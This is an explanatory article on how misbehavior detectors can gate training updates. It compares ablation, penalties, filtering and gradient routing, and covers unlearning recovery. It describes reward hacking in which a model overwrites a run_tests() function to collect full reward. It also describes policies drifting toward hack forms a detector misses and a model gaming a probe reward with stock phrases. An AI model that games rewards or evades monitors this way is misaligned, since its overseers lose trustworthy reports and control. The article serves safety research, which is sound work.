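# Why detectors too weak to remove a behavior can still gate training updates

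## What does a misbehavior detector do, and how can training use it?

A misbehavior detector scores text, or a language model's internal state as the model processes text, for behavior that the developers do not want. It may be a second language model, a list of suspicious words or a small classifier attached to the first model's internals. Developers can use the scores to monitor a model or to change it, either by trying to delete the behavior after training or by intervening during training. One way to intervene during training is gating, in which the detector's score for an example determines which parts of the model that example can change. The case for gating depends on the claim that a detector too weak to remove a behavior from a finished model may still be good enough to keep much of it out during training.

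### Activations, updates and rollouts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation or hidden state. An activation *h* with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector *v* of length one. The dot product *v·h* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. Many properties of a text, such as its language, can be detected from these dot products using one or a few directions.

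Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute its activations. For each training example, the training algorithm computes a loss, which is lower when the model does better, and a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. A gradient update then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each update usually uses a batch of examples, and the batch's gradient is a sum of one term per example, so a developer can drop or redirect one example's term without changing the others.

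In reinforcement learning the model has no model answers to copy. It writes its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a reward function gives each one a number. The model in this role is called the policy. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each rollout's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

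A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the developer did not intend. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment that allows this. The model gets a programming problem and a note that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. Code that compiles earns a reward of 0.5, and code that passes all the tests earns another 3.0. But if the model's answer contains its own definition of run_tests(), it replaces the real one. The model can therefore write a version that checks nothing, submit a wrong solution and earn the full 3.5.

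Suppose the model makes four attempts at one problem. One solves it honestly and earns a reward of 3.5. Another fails to solve it but overwrites the tests, and also earns 3.5. The other two fail without cheating and earn 0.5 each. Subtracting the mean (2.0) and dividing by the standard deviation (1.5) gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Because the hack and the honest solution have the same advantage, training reinforces both equally.

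### Kinds of detector

Some detectors are probes, small classifiers that developers train on a model's activations from labeled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version as a baseline. It takes the dot product of one weight vector *w* with the activation at each token, averages over the tokens, adds a constant and maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Running a second language model of similar size over every exchange could double the computation.

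A steering vector can do the same job with even less work. Researchers usually compute one by taking the difference between the average activations on bad examples and on good ones. They normally add the vector to a model's activations, or subtract it, to change the model's behavior, but its dot product with a new activation also gives a score. Unlike a probe, however, the vector isn't optimized to make that score separate good from bad.

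Other detectors read only the text. A keyword rule flags any example that contains certain words or patterns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that developers of large pretraining datasets rely on such rules and on lightweight classifiers because careful labels are too expensive at that scale. A language-model judge is slower and more flexible. It receives a written description of the unwanted behavior and returns a grade. Wong and colleagues prompted their judge to give a whole number from 0 to 10. Their prompt describes reward hacking and the evaluation process in general terms, omits the particular loophole, and includes a warning that comments in the code may misstate what the code does.

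The detector flags every example that scores above a chosen threshold. We set *m* = 1 for flagged examples and *m* = 0 for all others.

### How good is a detector?

Take 1,000 training examples, of which 100 are bad. A detector sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Good | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad examples that the detector flags, here 44 of 100, or 44%. The false positive rate is the share of good examples that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, here 44 of 89, or 49%. About half of this detector's flags are therefore wrong, even though it flags only 5% of good examples.

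Accuracy is a poor measure here. The detector classifies 899 of the 1,000 examples correctly, an accuracy of 89.9%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

Unlike recall and the false positive rate, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores of the good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the table has an AUROC of about 0.85. At a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 1%, it would catch only 20 of the bad examples and flag 9 good ones, for a precision of 69%. At a looser threshold, with a false positive rate of 20%, it would catch 74 bad examples but also flag 180 good ones, and precision would fall to 29%. A published AUROC alone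 is therefore not enough to work out how many good and bad examples a training run will lose.

Precision also depends on how common the behavior is. With recall at 44% and the false positive rate at 5%, precision is about 8% if only 1% of examples are bad and 90% if half are. This matters a lot in reinforcement learning, where a hack may be almost absent at the start of a run and make up most of the rollouts by the end.

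### What each use changes

*Ablation* works on a finished model. The developer takes the direction *v* that the detector has found and deletes it from every activation as the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* − (*v·h*)*v*. The parameters can stay as they are. Ablation makes no use of verdicts on individual examples. It needs *v* to be a direction through which the model produces the behavior, and a direction can separate bad examples from good ones without being that. (The word also covers setting a whole group of parameters to zero.)

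A *penalty* changes the objective. During reinforcement learning, the reward *r* becomes *r* − *λm*, where *λ* is the size of the penalty; in other kinds of training, the developer adds a similar term to the loss. By default, Wong and colleagues set *λ* equal to the reward for a correct solution, which is 3.0 in the coding environment. In the group of four rollouts above, a flag on the hack would cut its reward to 0.5 and its advantage from +1 to about −0.6, so the model would learn to do less of whatever it did in that rollout. The same would happen to an honest solution that the detector flagged by mistake.

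*Filtering* changes the dataset. The developer runs the detector once, before training, and keeps only the examples with *m* = 0. In the running case, 911 examples remain, 56 of them bad, so the bad share falls from 10% to about 6%. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, includes both a flat penalty during reinforcement learning and a one-time filter on the examples the model imitates beforehand. Unlike the filter, the penalty requires running the detector on new rollouts throughout training.

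*Gating* changes the update and leaves the objective and the dataset alone. Let *g* be the gradient from one example. Ordinary training adds up *g* over the batch. Screening, the simpler form of gating, adds up (1 − *m*)*g*, so a flagged rollout contributes nothing. The flagged rollout is also left out of the group's average. In the group of four, the honest solution would then have an advantage of about +1.4 and the two failures about −0.7 each, while the hack would have none. As with filtering, the model learns nothing from flagged material, but the detector has to run again on every batch, on text the model has just written.

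Routing, the other form, divides the parameters into a kept part, which the developer will deploy, and a removable part. The kept parameters receive (1 − *m*)*g*, as they would under screening. The removable parameters also receive *g* from flagged examples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops a reinforcement learning version. In that version, the hack in the group of four would keep its 3.5 reward and a positive advantage, and the model would learn to hack. The developer hopes that it learns this in the removable part, and deletes that part after training.

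| Use | What it changes | The 89 flagged examples | The 56 missed bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Activations of a finished model | Have already taught the model | Have already taught the model |
| Penalty | Reward or loss | Lose reward or add to the loss | Count in full, with no penalty |
| Filtering | Dataset | Leave before training starts | Stay and update all parameters |
| Screening | Which rollouts update the model | Update nothing | Update all parameters |
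| Routing | Which parameters an example updates | Update removable parameters only | Can update both parts |

Routing differs most from the two methods that discard data in the last column. A bad example that a filter misses can only update parameters that will be kept. Under routing, it can also update the removable part, and if that part already handles the behavior, most of the learning may happen there. This effect is called absorption, and the share of the learning that still reaches the kept parameters is called leakage.

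### Random errors and blind spots

The count of 56 missed examples doesn't show whether they have anything in common. If the detector's errors are random, every bad example has the same 56% chance of being missed, whatever it looks like. Wong and colleagues simulate such detectors by flipping some of the true labels at random, so the policy has no pattern in the errors to learn.

A blind spot is a form of the behavior that the detector systematically misses. In a small example from Ward and colleagues, a model answers simple questions, such as what color a banana is, and a flawed reward function adds a bonus for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The detector is a keyword rule that flags all of these words except "indeed". The answer "A banana is actually yellow" gets the bonus and is flagged, but "A banana is indeed yellow" gets the same bonus and is never flagged.

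Recall alone can't distinguish the two situations because it is an average over the forms that the behavior takes. If form *k* makes up a share *p* of the bad examples and the detector catches a fraction *R* of that form, overall recall is the sum of *p* × *R* over all forms. The 44% in the running case could mean that the detector has a 44% chance of catching each form, or that 44 of the 100 bad examples belong to a form it always catches and 56 to a form it never does. Precision, the false positive rate and the table of counts would be the same in both cases. Most real detectors presumably fall between these extremes.

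The difference between a blind spot and random errors can matter even in a fixed dataset, because a blind spot may leave one form of the behavior untouched while random errors still allow every form to be reduced. In a fixed dataset, though, the 56 missed examples stay the same throughout training. When a policy generates its own data, the mix of forms can change. Hacks of the missed form get full reward and become more common in the next batch, so recall falls even though the detector is the same. In the extreme case, the policy moves entirely to the form that the detector never catches, and recall drops from 44% to zero. Training also changes the activations that a probe reads, so a probe may become less accurate even on forms it used to catch. Measurements made before training may therefore not apply to the examples that the policy produces a few hundred steps later.

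It is therefore not obvious whether the detector in the running case is good enough, and the answer may depend on how training uses it. Its 45 false alarms make a filter discard some useful data, but with a penalty they train the model to avoid good behavior. A filter also lets the detector's 56 misses through, and a policy may learn to produce more of them, though they might do little harm under routing.

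## Why can a direction that detects a behavior fail to remove it?

If a detector measures how far activations extend along a direction *v*, deleting *v* from the finished model sometimes removes the behavior, but it can also fail. The model may also use other directions to produce the behavior, and those remain after the deletion. Or *v* may track something that accompanies the behavior but that the model doesn't use to produce it.

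### Projection and spanning

Ablation replaces each activation *h* with *h′* = *h* − (*v·h*)*v*, which removes its component along *v*. Because *v* has length one, *v·h′* = *v·h* − *v·h* = 0. A detector that measures the component along *v* then gives every example the same score, whether or not the model still shows the behavior. The component along any direction *w* perpendicular to *v* is unchanged, since *w·h′* = *w·h*. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, ablating one direction leaves the other 2,303 dimensions unchanged.

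To ablate several directions, the developer makes them perpendicular to one another and subtracts the component along each. This removes the behavior completely if the directions together span every direction through which the model produces it.

Suppose that five independent directions each separate bad examples from good ones by 1.5 standard deviations. If the scores of the two classes form bell curves of equal width with centers *d* standard deviations apart, AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. One direction alone has an AUROC of 0.86 and a recall of 44% at a false positive rate of 5%, which matches the detector in the running case to within rounding. Adding all five readings widens the gap between the classes fivefold, to 7.5, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √5, so *d* is 7.5/√5 = 3.35 and AUROC is 0.991.

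Deleting the one direction that the first detector uses lowers that detector's AUROC to 0.5, but a new detector that uses the other four directions still reaches 0.983.

| Directions deleted | AUROC of a new detector on the rest | Its recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.983 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.967 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.933 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.856 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5% |

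These figures measure what can still be decoded from the activations after the direction is deleted. The behavior survives if later layers can use any of that remaining information to produce it, and disappears if they used only the deleted direction.

The example also depends on the detector having found only one of the five directions. Their sum is also a single direction, and in this idealized case deleting it would make the bad and good examples indistinguishable. So deleting one direction can be enough, but a detector with 44% recall has probably found only part of that sum.

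### Is the information gone?

Training a new probe on the ablated activations takes little compute and checks whether the information is still there. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) did this for small models that track a running quantity, such as whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones (parity) or how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. In one parity model, the original probe was 98.7% accurate, and a new probe trained after the ablation was 98.8% accurate. In 58 of 60 runs that deleted one direction, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's.

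For example, suppose the model writes a label *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction gives (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read *y* perfectly from the second coordinate. If the rest of the model also uses the second coordinate, its behavior does not change. If it uses the first, it fails at the task even though *y* is still present. Jiang observed both patterns. In a transformer trained on brackets, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe was still perfect, so a change in behavior does not prove that ablation erased the information.

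The usual way to handle redundancy is to delete more directions. In iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020), researchers fit a probe, delete its direction, and repeat on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) deletes the same set of directions while the model runs and observes what the model can no longer do. Jiang combined the two methods and compared the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. Deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy on parity and a task of composing permutations. Deleting the full set removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 4%. The models had therefore been using the information, even though deleting one direction had little effect.

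Erasure on that scale would damage much else in the model, though. The layers had 128 dimensions, and on these two tasks the procedure deleted an average of 66 to 100 of them, often stopping only because it had reached its limit of 100. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions removed 31% to 64% of the models' accuracy. In one run, the procedure finished after deleting 23 directions, and the model still solved the task even though probes were at chance. Perhaps the model held the information in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect, or computed the answer in another way.

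LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, finds its edit in one step instead of a long loop. A linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activations, so LEACE computes the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. For a behavior that is either present or absent, this takes a single direction, which LEACE chooses based on how the activations vary. But the guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the examples used to compute the averages. The later layers of a language model are not linear, and new prompts may differ from those examples.

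Language models also have this redundancy. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how models represent the assistant and other personas, found that ablating a single feature rarely changed the associated behavior, and attributes this to other features that also carry it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a probe that predicts how errors propagate through a model's written reasoning. Pushing activations along one direction changed at most 5% of cases in the only category where any cases changed, while pushing along eight directions changed 14 of 57, about a quarter.

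### Refusal, where one direction can suffice

The best-known success of ablation is Arditi and colleagues' 2024 work on refusal. They found a direction by taking the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Deleting that direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, confirmed the result and found a limit to it. They tested up to five directions in two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough and more added little. They then instructed the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, and built new directions from refusing and compliant answers to harmless questions. Deleting even five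 of these did not reliably stop the refusals. It had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's text incoherent. Each condition had only 50 test prompts, but the trained and instructed refusals clearly responded differently to deletion, even though their wording was nearly the same.

Even when one direction is enough to control a behavior, others may be too. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of refusal directions, with up to five perpendicular axes, in every model tested. Any mixture of the axes with non-negative weights can control refusal. This redundancy differs from that in the five-direction example. If later layers produce the behavior only when several signals are present together, deleting any one of them can be enough to remove it, but if any one signal is sufficient, all of them must be deleted.

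A direction computed from examples of one kind of refusal can also fail to remove other kinds. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech, asking for missing information or pointing out that the model has no body. Many pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Deleting the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

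The same researchers then computed a single direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds. On a shared set of prompts, deleting it reversed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Deleting directions computed from individual kinds reversed between 0% and 74%. This fits the arithmetic above, in which deleting the sum of the five directions works but deleting only one doesn't. It also suggests that a developer who knows only some forms of a behavior will tend to find a direction that removes only those forms.

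### When the direction tracks a correlate

Suppose a behavior depends on one direction, *u*, and a perpendicular direction, *c*, tracks the prompt's formality. In the labeled data, bad examples lie on average 1 unit further along *u* than good ones and 3 units further along *c*. Within each class, activations vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 along *u* and 1.5 along *c*. Both directions therefore separate the classes by two standard deviations.

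The difference of means ignores this. It compares the gaps in raw units, 1 and 3, so the resulting unit vector is

*v* = 0.32*u* + 0.95*c*,

which points mostly along formality. As a detector, *v* is good, with an AUROC of 0.94. But take an example with coordinates *a* along *u* and *b* along *c*, measured from the average good example. Ablating *v* changes its coordinate along *u* from *a* to 0.9*a* − 0.3*b*. For a bad example of ordinary formality (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), 90% of the signal survives. If the prompt is less formal than usual (*b* = −1), the signal rises to 1.2, and the ablation may strengthen the behavior. It removes the signal fully only when *b* is 3, the average for bad examples in the labeled data.

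*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), by Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues at the company Alomana, describes a real case in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers asked the model questions about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference between the mean activations for the two sets gave a direction that separated them perfectly (AUROC 1.000). When the researchers added this direction to the activations, however, the model refused less often and made up more answers. They concluded that the direction had mostly captured differences in how the prompts were built.

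For another behavior, the model's usual wrapping of JSON output in markdown code fences, one direction worked for both detection and removal. Galeone and colleagues computed it by subtracting the output weights for a fence marker from those for an opening brace. The direction distinguished fenced from clean output, and adding it removed the fences from every test query. Contrary to their hopes, the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one did not predict which behaviors a developer could steer. When they measured it the same way for both kinds of behavior, the angle was close to a right angle whether or not steering worked, so a developer has to try the intervention to find out.

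Other experiments have distinguished the information a probe detects from the information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features matched a probe's direction and also had a large estimated effect on the model's true-or-false answers, while others matched only the probe. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as ablating the shared ones, but ablating the shared ones flipped far more answers. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compared two probes that were almost equally accurate. The probe for caution about risk explained 79.5% of the variation in that trait, and the probe for eagerness to use tools explained 79.2%. The tool-use vector steered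 the model, but the risk vector never increased caution.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

A developer can use a direction *v* to detect a behavior, steer it or silence it. Silencing, or ablation, removes only the component along *v* that is already present, whereas steering can subtract any amount of *v*. A large enough push along a direction that the model doesn't normally use can still disrupt the behavior, so successful steering is not evidence that silencing will work.

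In 2026, an independent researcher tested all three on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The directions came from either a difference of means or logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. Steering worked in every setting, but silencing did not.

| Model and behavior | Did the difference of means silence it? | Did logistic regression silence it? |
|---|---|---|
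| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, the rate rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No (AUROC 0.49) | No, at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

Neither method was consistently better. The difference of means for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.49, so it did not detect refusal and isn't a case of detection without control. The Gemma result is such a case, and the rise of 3 points is what we would expect from the formality example if the ablation removed a correlate of refusal.

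The proposed remedy is a simple form of whitening that finds the direction along which activations vary most within the classes, removes it, and recomputes the difference of means. In the formality example, activations vary most along *c*, so this would recover *u* exactly. In Gemma, the whitened direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points, whereas the original direction raised it by 3. Whitening can also remove useful signal, as it did for refusal in Llama-3. The researcher therefore kept the original direction if its cosine similarity with the whitened one was at least 0.80. The similarity was 0.12 for Mistral, 0.54 for Gemma, at least 0.92 for refusal in Llama-3, and 1.00 for sycophancy.

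In 22 tests, this rule identified all 17 directions that could suppress the behavior and gave a warning for the other 5. But the researcher chose the 0.80 cutoff after seeing these results, which cover only two behaviors in a few small models. No test on new behaviors has yet shown whether that cutoff is a good one.

### A near-perfect probe that did not steer

A better detector does not necessarily help remove a behavior. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. When the probe picked one of 16 solutions from the model, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%.

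The probe's direction could almost perfectly sort right answers from wrong ones, but adding it to the activations gave no visible control over which kind the model produced. At three strengths, accuracy was between 7 points lower and 2 points higher than with a random direction. The test used 97 partial solutions, too few to rule out an effect of several points. The students tested steering with the direction but did not try ablating it.

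They then used the probe's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct solutions during training fell from 57% to 32%. On new puzzles, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55% to 24%. A second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, showed why. The probe had learned to associate correctness with phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". After training, every solution contained at least three of these stock phrases, compared with 15% of solutions from the model that supplied the probe's training data, and the phrases were no longer related to whether the arithmetic was right.

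After the first run, the direction seemed to gain some control over the model. At one of the three strengths, adding it gave accuracy 8 points higher than adding a random direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret this to mean that training turned a correlate into a cause. But with about a hundred examples, a difference of 8 points could easily be chance, and at the highest strength the random direction gave higher accuracy.

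Another experiment used the same probe to select which rollouts the model learned from. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle, an exact checker supplied the reward, and the four solutions with the lowest probe scores had no effect on the update. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 58.3% under ordinary training, which is not a significant difference. The probe's direction had no visible steering effect and had failed badly as a reward, but it did no evident harm as a selector. Because the checker was never wrong, this result provides little evidence about how a detector would perform with a flawed reward.

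### Unlearning after training

A developer doesn't have to rely on one direction. Unlearning methods use a forget set of unwanted examples and a retain set of ordinary ones to change a finished model's parameters so that it can no longer produce certain content. One of the best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024.

RMU picks a random direction *u* and a size *c* and then trains a few layers to minimize a loss with two parts, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) sets out as

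loss = average of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² on the forget set + *α* × average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on the retain set.

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the original model's activation at that layer, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The first part drives activations on unwanted text toward a meaningless point. The second part keeps activations on other text where they were. Unlike ablation, RMU doesn't require the developer to know which direction carries the knowledge.

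But it may not remove that knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, found that RMU works mostly by flooding the activations with "junk" when a hazardous topic comes up. Removing the junk made the model coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge. Ablation can be similarly shallow. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, deleting a single feature stopped Gemma 3 from writing French but left its comprehension intact.

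A common test is to train the unlearned model a little more, which is called fine-tuning, and see whether the knowledge returns. If the new training text contains the answers, the model may learn them again. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) therefore uses paragraphs on the same topic that leave the answers out, so any knowledge that returns must come from what the model still holds. Similarly, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They chose the split so that the two parts shared little information. Two of their tests come from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the third covers the years of historical events.

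| Accuracy (%) | Original model | After RMU | RMU, then fine-tuning | After the strongest combination | The combination, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

Fine-tuning restored about 90% of what RMU had suppressed in cybersecurity, 62% in biology and 88% for the years. According to Xiao and colleagues, unlearning mainly changes the directions along which activations vary most. Many examples share these dominant directions, so training on some of the examples repairs them for the rest. In their simplified model, the recovered share along a direction with variance *σ*² after *T* steps of fine-tuning is about 1 − exp(−*kσ*²*T*), for some constant *k*. By the time a dominant direction has recovered 95%, one with a hundredth of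 its variance has recovered only 3%.

The last two columns of the table show a method that uses this idea. It disrupts the outputs of the model's internal blocks, but concentrates the change in minor directions and leaves the dominant ones alone. Fine-tuning then restored only 4 to 6 points. Part of the method comes from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), which offers a related explanation, that unlearning breaks general-purpose representations and almost any further training text can repair them. RMU caused such damage in these experiments, lowering accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65% to between 46% and 57%. The strongest combination left it almost unchanged.

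If that explanation is right, training on even unrelated text should undo some unlearning, and experiments have found that it does. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several unlearned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps of eight examples each. Training on text from the forget set or on harmless biology papers restored nearly all the accuracy on the biology test. For RMU, training on Wikipedia articles was enough to do this. The paper's own method was more resistant to training on Wikipedia, but not to training on the biology papers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when trained on separate, harmless data.

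A model can also resist fine-tuning because it is damaged. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a model unlearned with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy on the forgotten material after modest fine-tuning. Some other unlearned models regained very little because their general abilities had collapsed, leaving little to recover.

Two papers from November 2026 refine this account. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned a tenth of a dataset and were then fine-tuned on a tenth of what they had forgotten. With ordinary parameter updates, the content that RMU had suppressed came back sharply. Updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole slowed its return. A model that had never seen the forgotten data scored low on it throughout the same fine-tuning, so the extra recovery in the unlearned models did not come from the new training alone. *Representational Inertia* (2026)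 recovers suppressed knowledge without fine-tuning, by inserting activations from the original model into the unlearned one. The original model might be supplying the answers in that test, but a direction computed from the unlearned model alone also closed part of the gap between the two models, so the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge.

These results matter most when outsiders can fine-tune a model, either because its parameters are public or because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. They also matter to a developer who wants to keep training the model after unlearning, since harmless new data may unintentionally bring the unwanted knowledge back. McKinney and colleagues found that developers who still control the parameters can partly fix this by applying the same unlearning update again after fine-tuning. This suppressed much of the recovered knowledge, and it worked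 better with their method than with RMU.

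## Why can choosing which examples update the model need less?

Ablation and unlearning start from a model that has already learned the behavior, so the developer has to find everything in the model that produces it. A gate acts earlier, on each training example's gradient, so the detector only has to decide whether that example is bad.

### One verdict per example

Because a gate multiplies an example's gradient by 1 − *m*, a flagged example changes none of the kept parameters. The gradient has one number for every parameter, so it includes every change the example would make. If a bad example would strengthen five different routes to the behavior, blocking its gradient prevents all five changes, even if nobody knows what the routes are or how many there are.

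The gradients can be arranged in a table with one row per example and one column per direction. Removing a direction deletes a column, while a gate deletes rows. A developer has to know which directions matter to delete the right columns, but needs only a list of bad examples to delete the right rows.

In the running case, suppose that each of the 100 bad examples pushes the model one unit along each of five directions, for a total of 500 units, and that the detector uses one of those directions. Deleting that direction from every gradient removes 100 units and leaves 400 along the other four. A gate with 44% recall blocks 44 of the bad examples, which removes 220 units and leaves 56 along each direction. The gate therefore reduces the push along all five directions, including the four the detector doesn't use, but eliminates none of them. Better recall would let the gate remove more, whereas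 deleting one direction would leave 400 units however well the detector sorted the examples.

This argument assumes that only the bad examples teach the behavior, but Wong and colleagues found a case where other examples taught it too. They screened rollouts with perfect labels, so no successful reward hack updated the model, yet hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Training had continued to reinforce rollouts in which the model wrote its own test function without gaining from it, either because the function failed or because the solution was correct anyway. These rollouts did not count as hacks, but they taught the model most of what it needed for hacking. The detector's definition of "bad" may therefore need to be broader than the behavior itself.

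### When a correlate is enough

A detector can also work as a gate if it tracks something that plays no part in producing the behavior. In the formality example, the behavior depended only on the direction *u*, while *c* tracked the prompt's formality, which tended to be higher in bad examples. Deleting *c* from the finished model would not affect the behavior, but a detector that uses only *c* catches 64% of the bad examples at a false positive rate of 5%. For each one it catches, the gate holds back the whole gradient, including the part that would have changed the model along *u*.

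This works only while the correlation holds on the training data. If bad prompts were no more formal than good ones, the detector would flag 5% of each, and the gate would just discard examples at random. With a fixed dataset, the developer can check the correlation on a labeled sample, but in reinforcement learning, the model's outputs can change until the correlation disappears.

The 36% of bad examples that such a detector misses are the ones with the least formal prompts, so the model may learn to misbehave mainly when a prompt is informal.

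### How much exposure remains

Let *b* be the share of examples that are bad, *R* the detector's recall and *F* its false positive rate. The average gradient that reaches the kept parameters is

*b*(1 − *R*)*B* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*)*G*,

where *B* is the average gradient of the missed bad examples and *G* that of the unflagged good ones. Among the examples that still update those parameters, the bad share is

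*b*′ = *b*(1 − *R*) / [*b*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*)].

In the running case this gives 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.855), or 6.1%, down from 10%.

The gate multiplies the ratio of bad to good examples by (1 − *R*)/(1 − *F*), whatever the ratio was before. Here the factor is 0.59. If recall *R* is no higher than the false positive rate *F*, the factor is at least 1 and the gate is useless. With the stricter threshold from the running case (20% recall, 1% false positives), the bad share falls only to 8.2%. With the looser one (74% recall, 20% false positives), it falls to 3.5%, but 180 good examples no longer update the kept parameters. Reaching a 1% bad share while flagging only 5% of good examples would take a recall of about 91%.

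The formula for the bad share counts every example equally, although some affect the model more than others. If each of the 56 missed examples had twice the effect of each of the 44 flagged ones, the gate would remove only 28% of the total effect instead of 44%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which studies models that learn broad misbehavior from narrow bad data, reports that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but that the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes. A detector that catches the influential examples for one model may therefore miss them for another.

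Even a large cut in exposure may only delay learning. Under ordinary training, the model would have seen 56 bad examples in the first 560 of the 1,000. If 56 are enough to teach the behavior, the gated model will learn it too, but later in the run. Routing may do better if the removable parameters absorb some of what the missed examples teach.

### When is less exposure enough?

The answer depends partly on whether the model can distinguish the situations in the bad examples from those in the good ones. If it learns by imitation and can't distinguish them, it minimizes its loss by misbehaving as often as the examples do, so cutting the bad share from 10% to 6.1% lowers the rate of misbehavior by the same amount. If it can distinguish them, the good examples no longer counteract the bad ones. The model then minimizes its loss by misbehaving every time it is in a situation like those in the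 56 missed examples, and with enough training it may come close to doing so.

In reinforcement learning, the share of bad examples changes as the model trains. When the gate misses a hack with a positive advantage, the update makes further hacks more likely, and the gate misses some of those too. A weak gate slows this growth but doesn't limit how far it can go.

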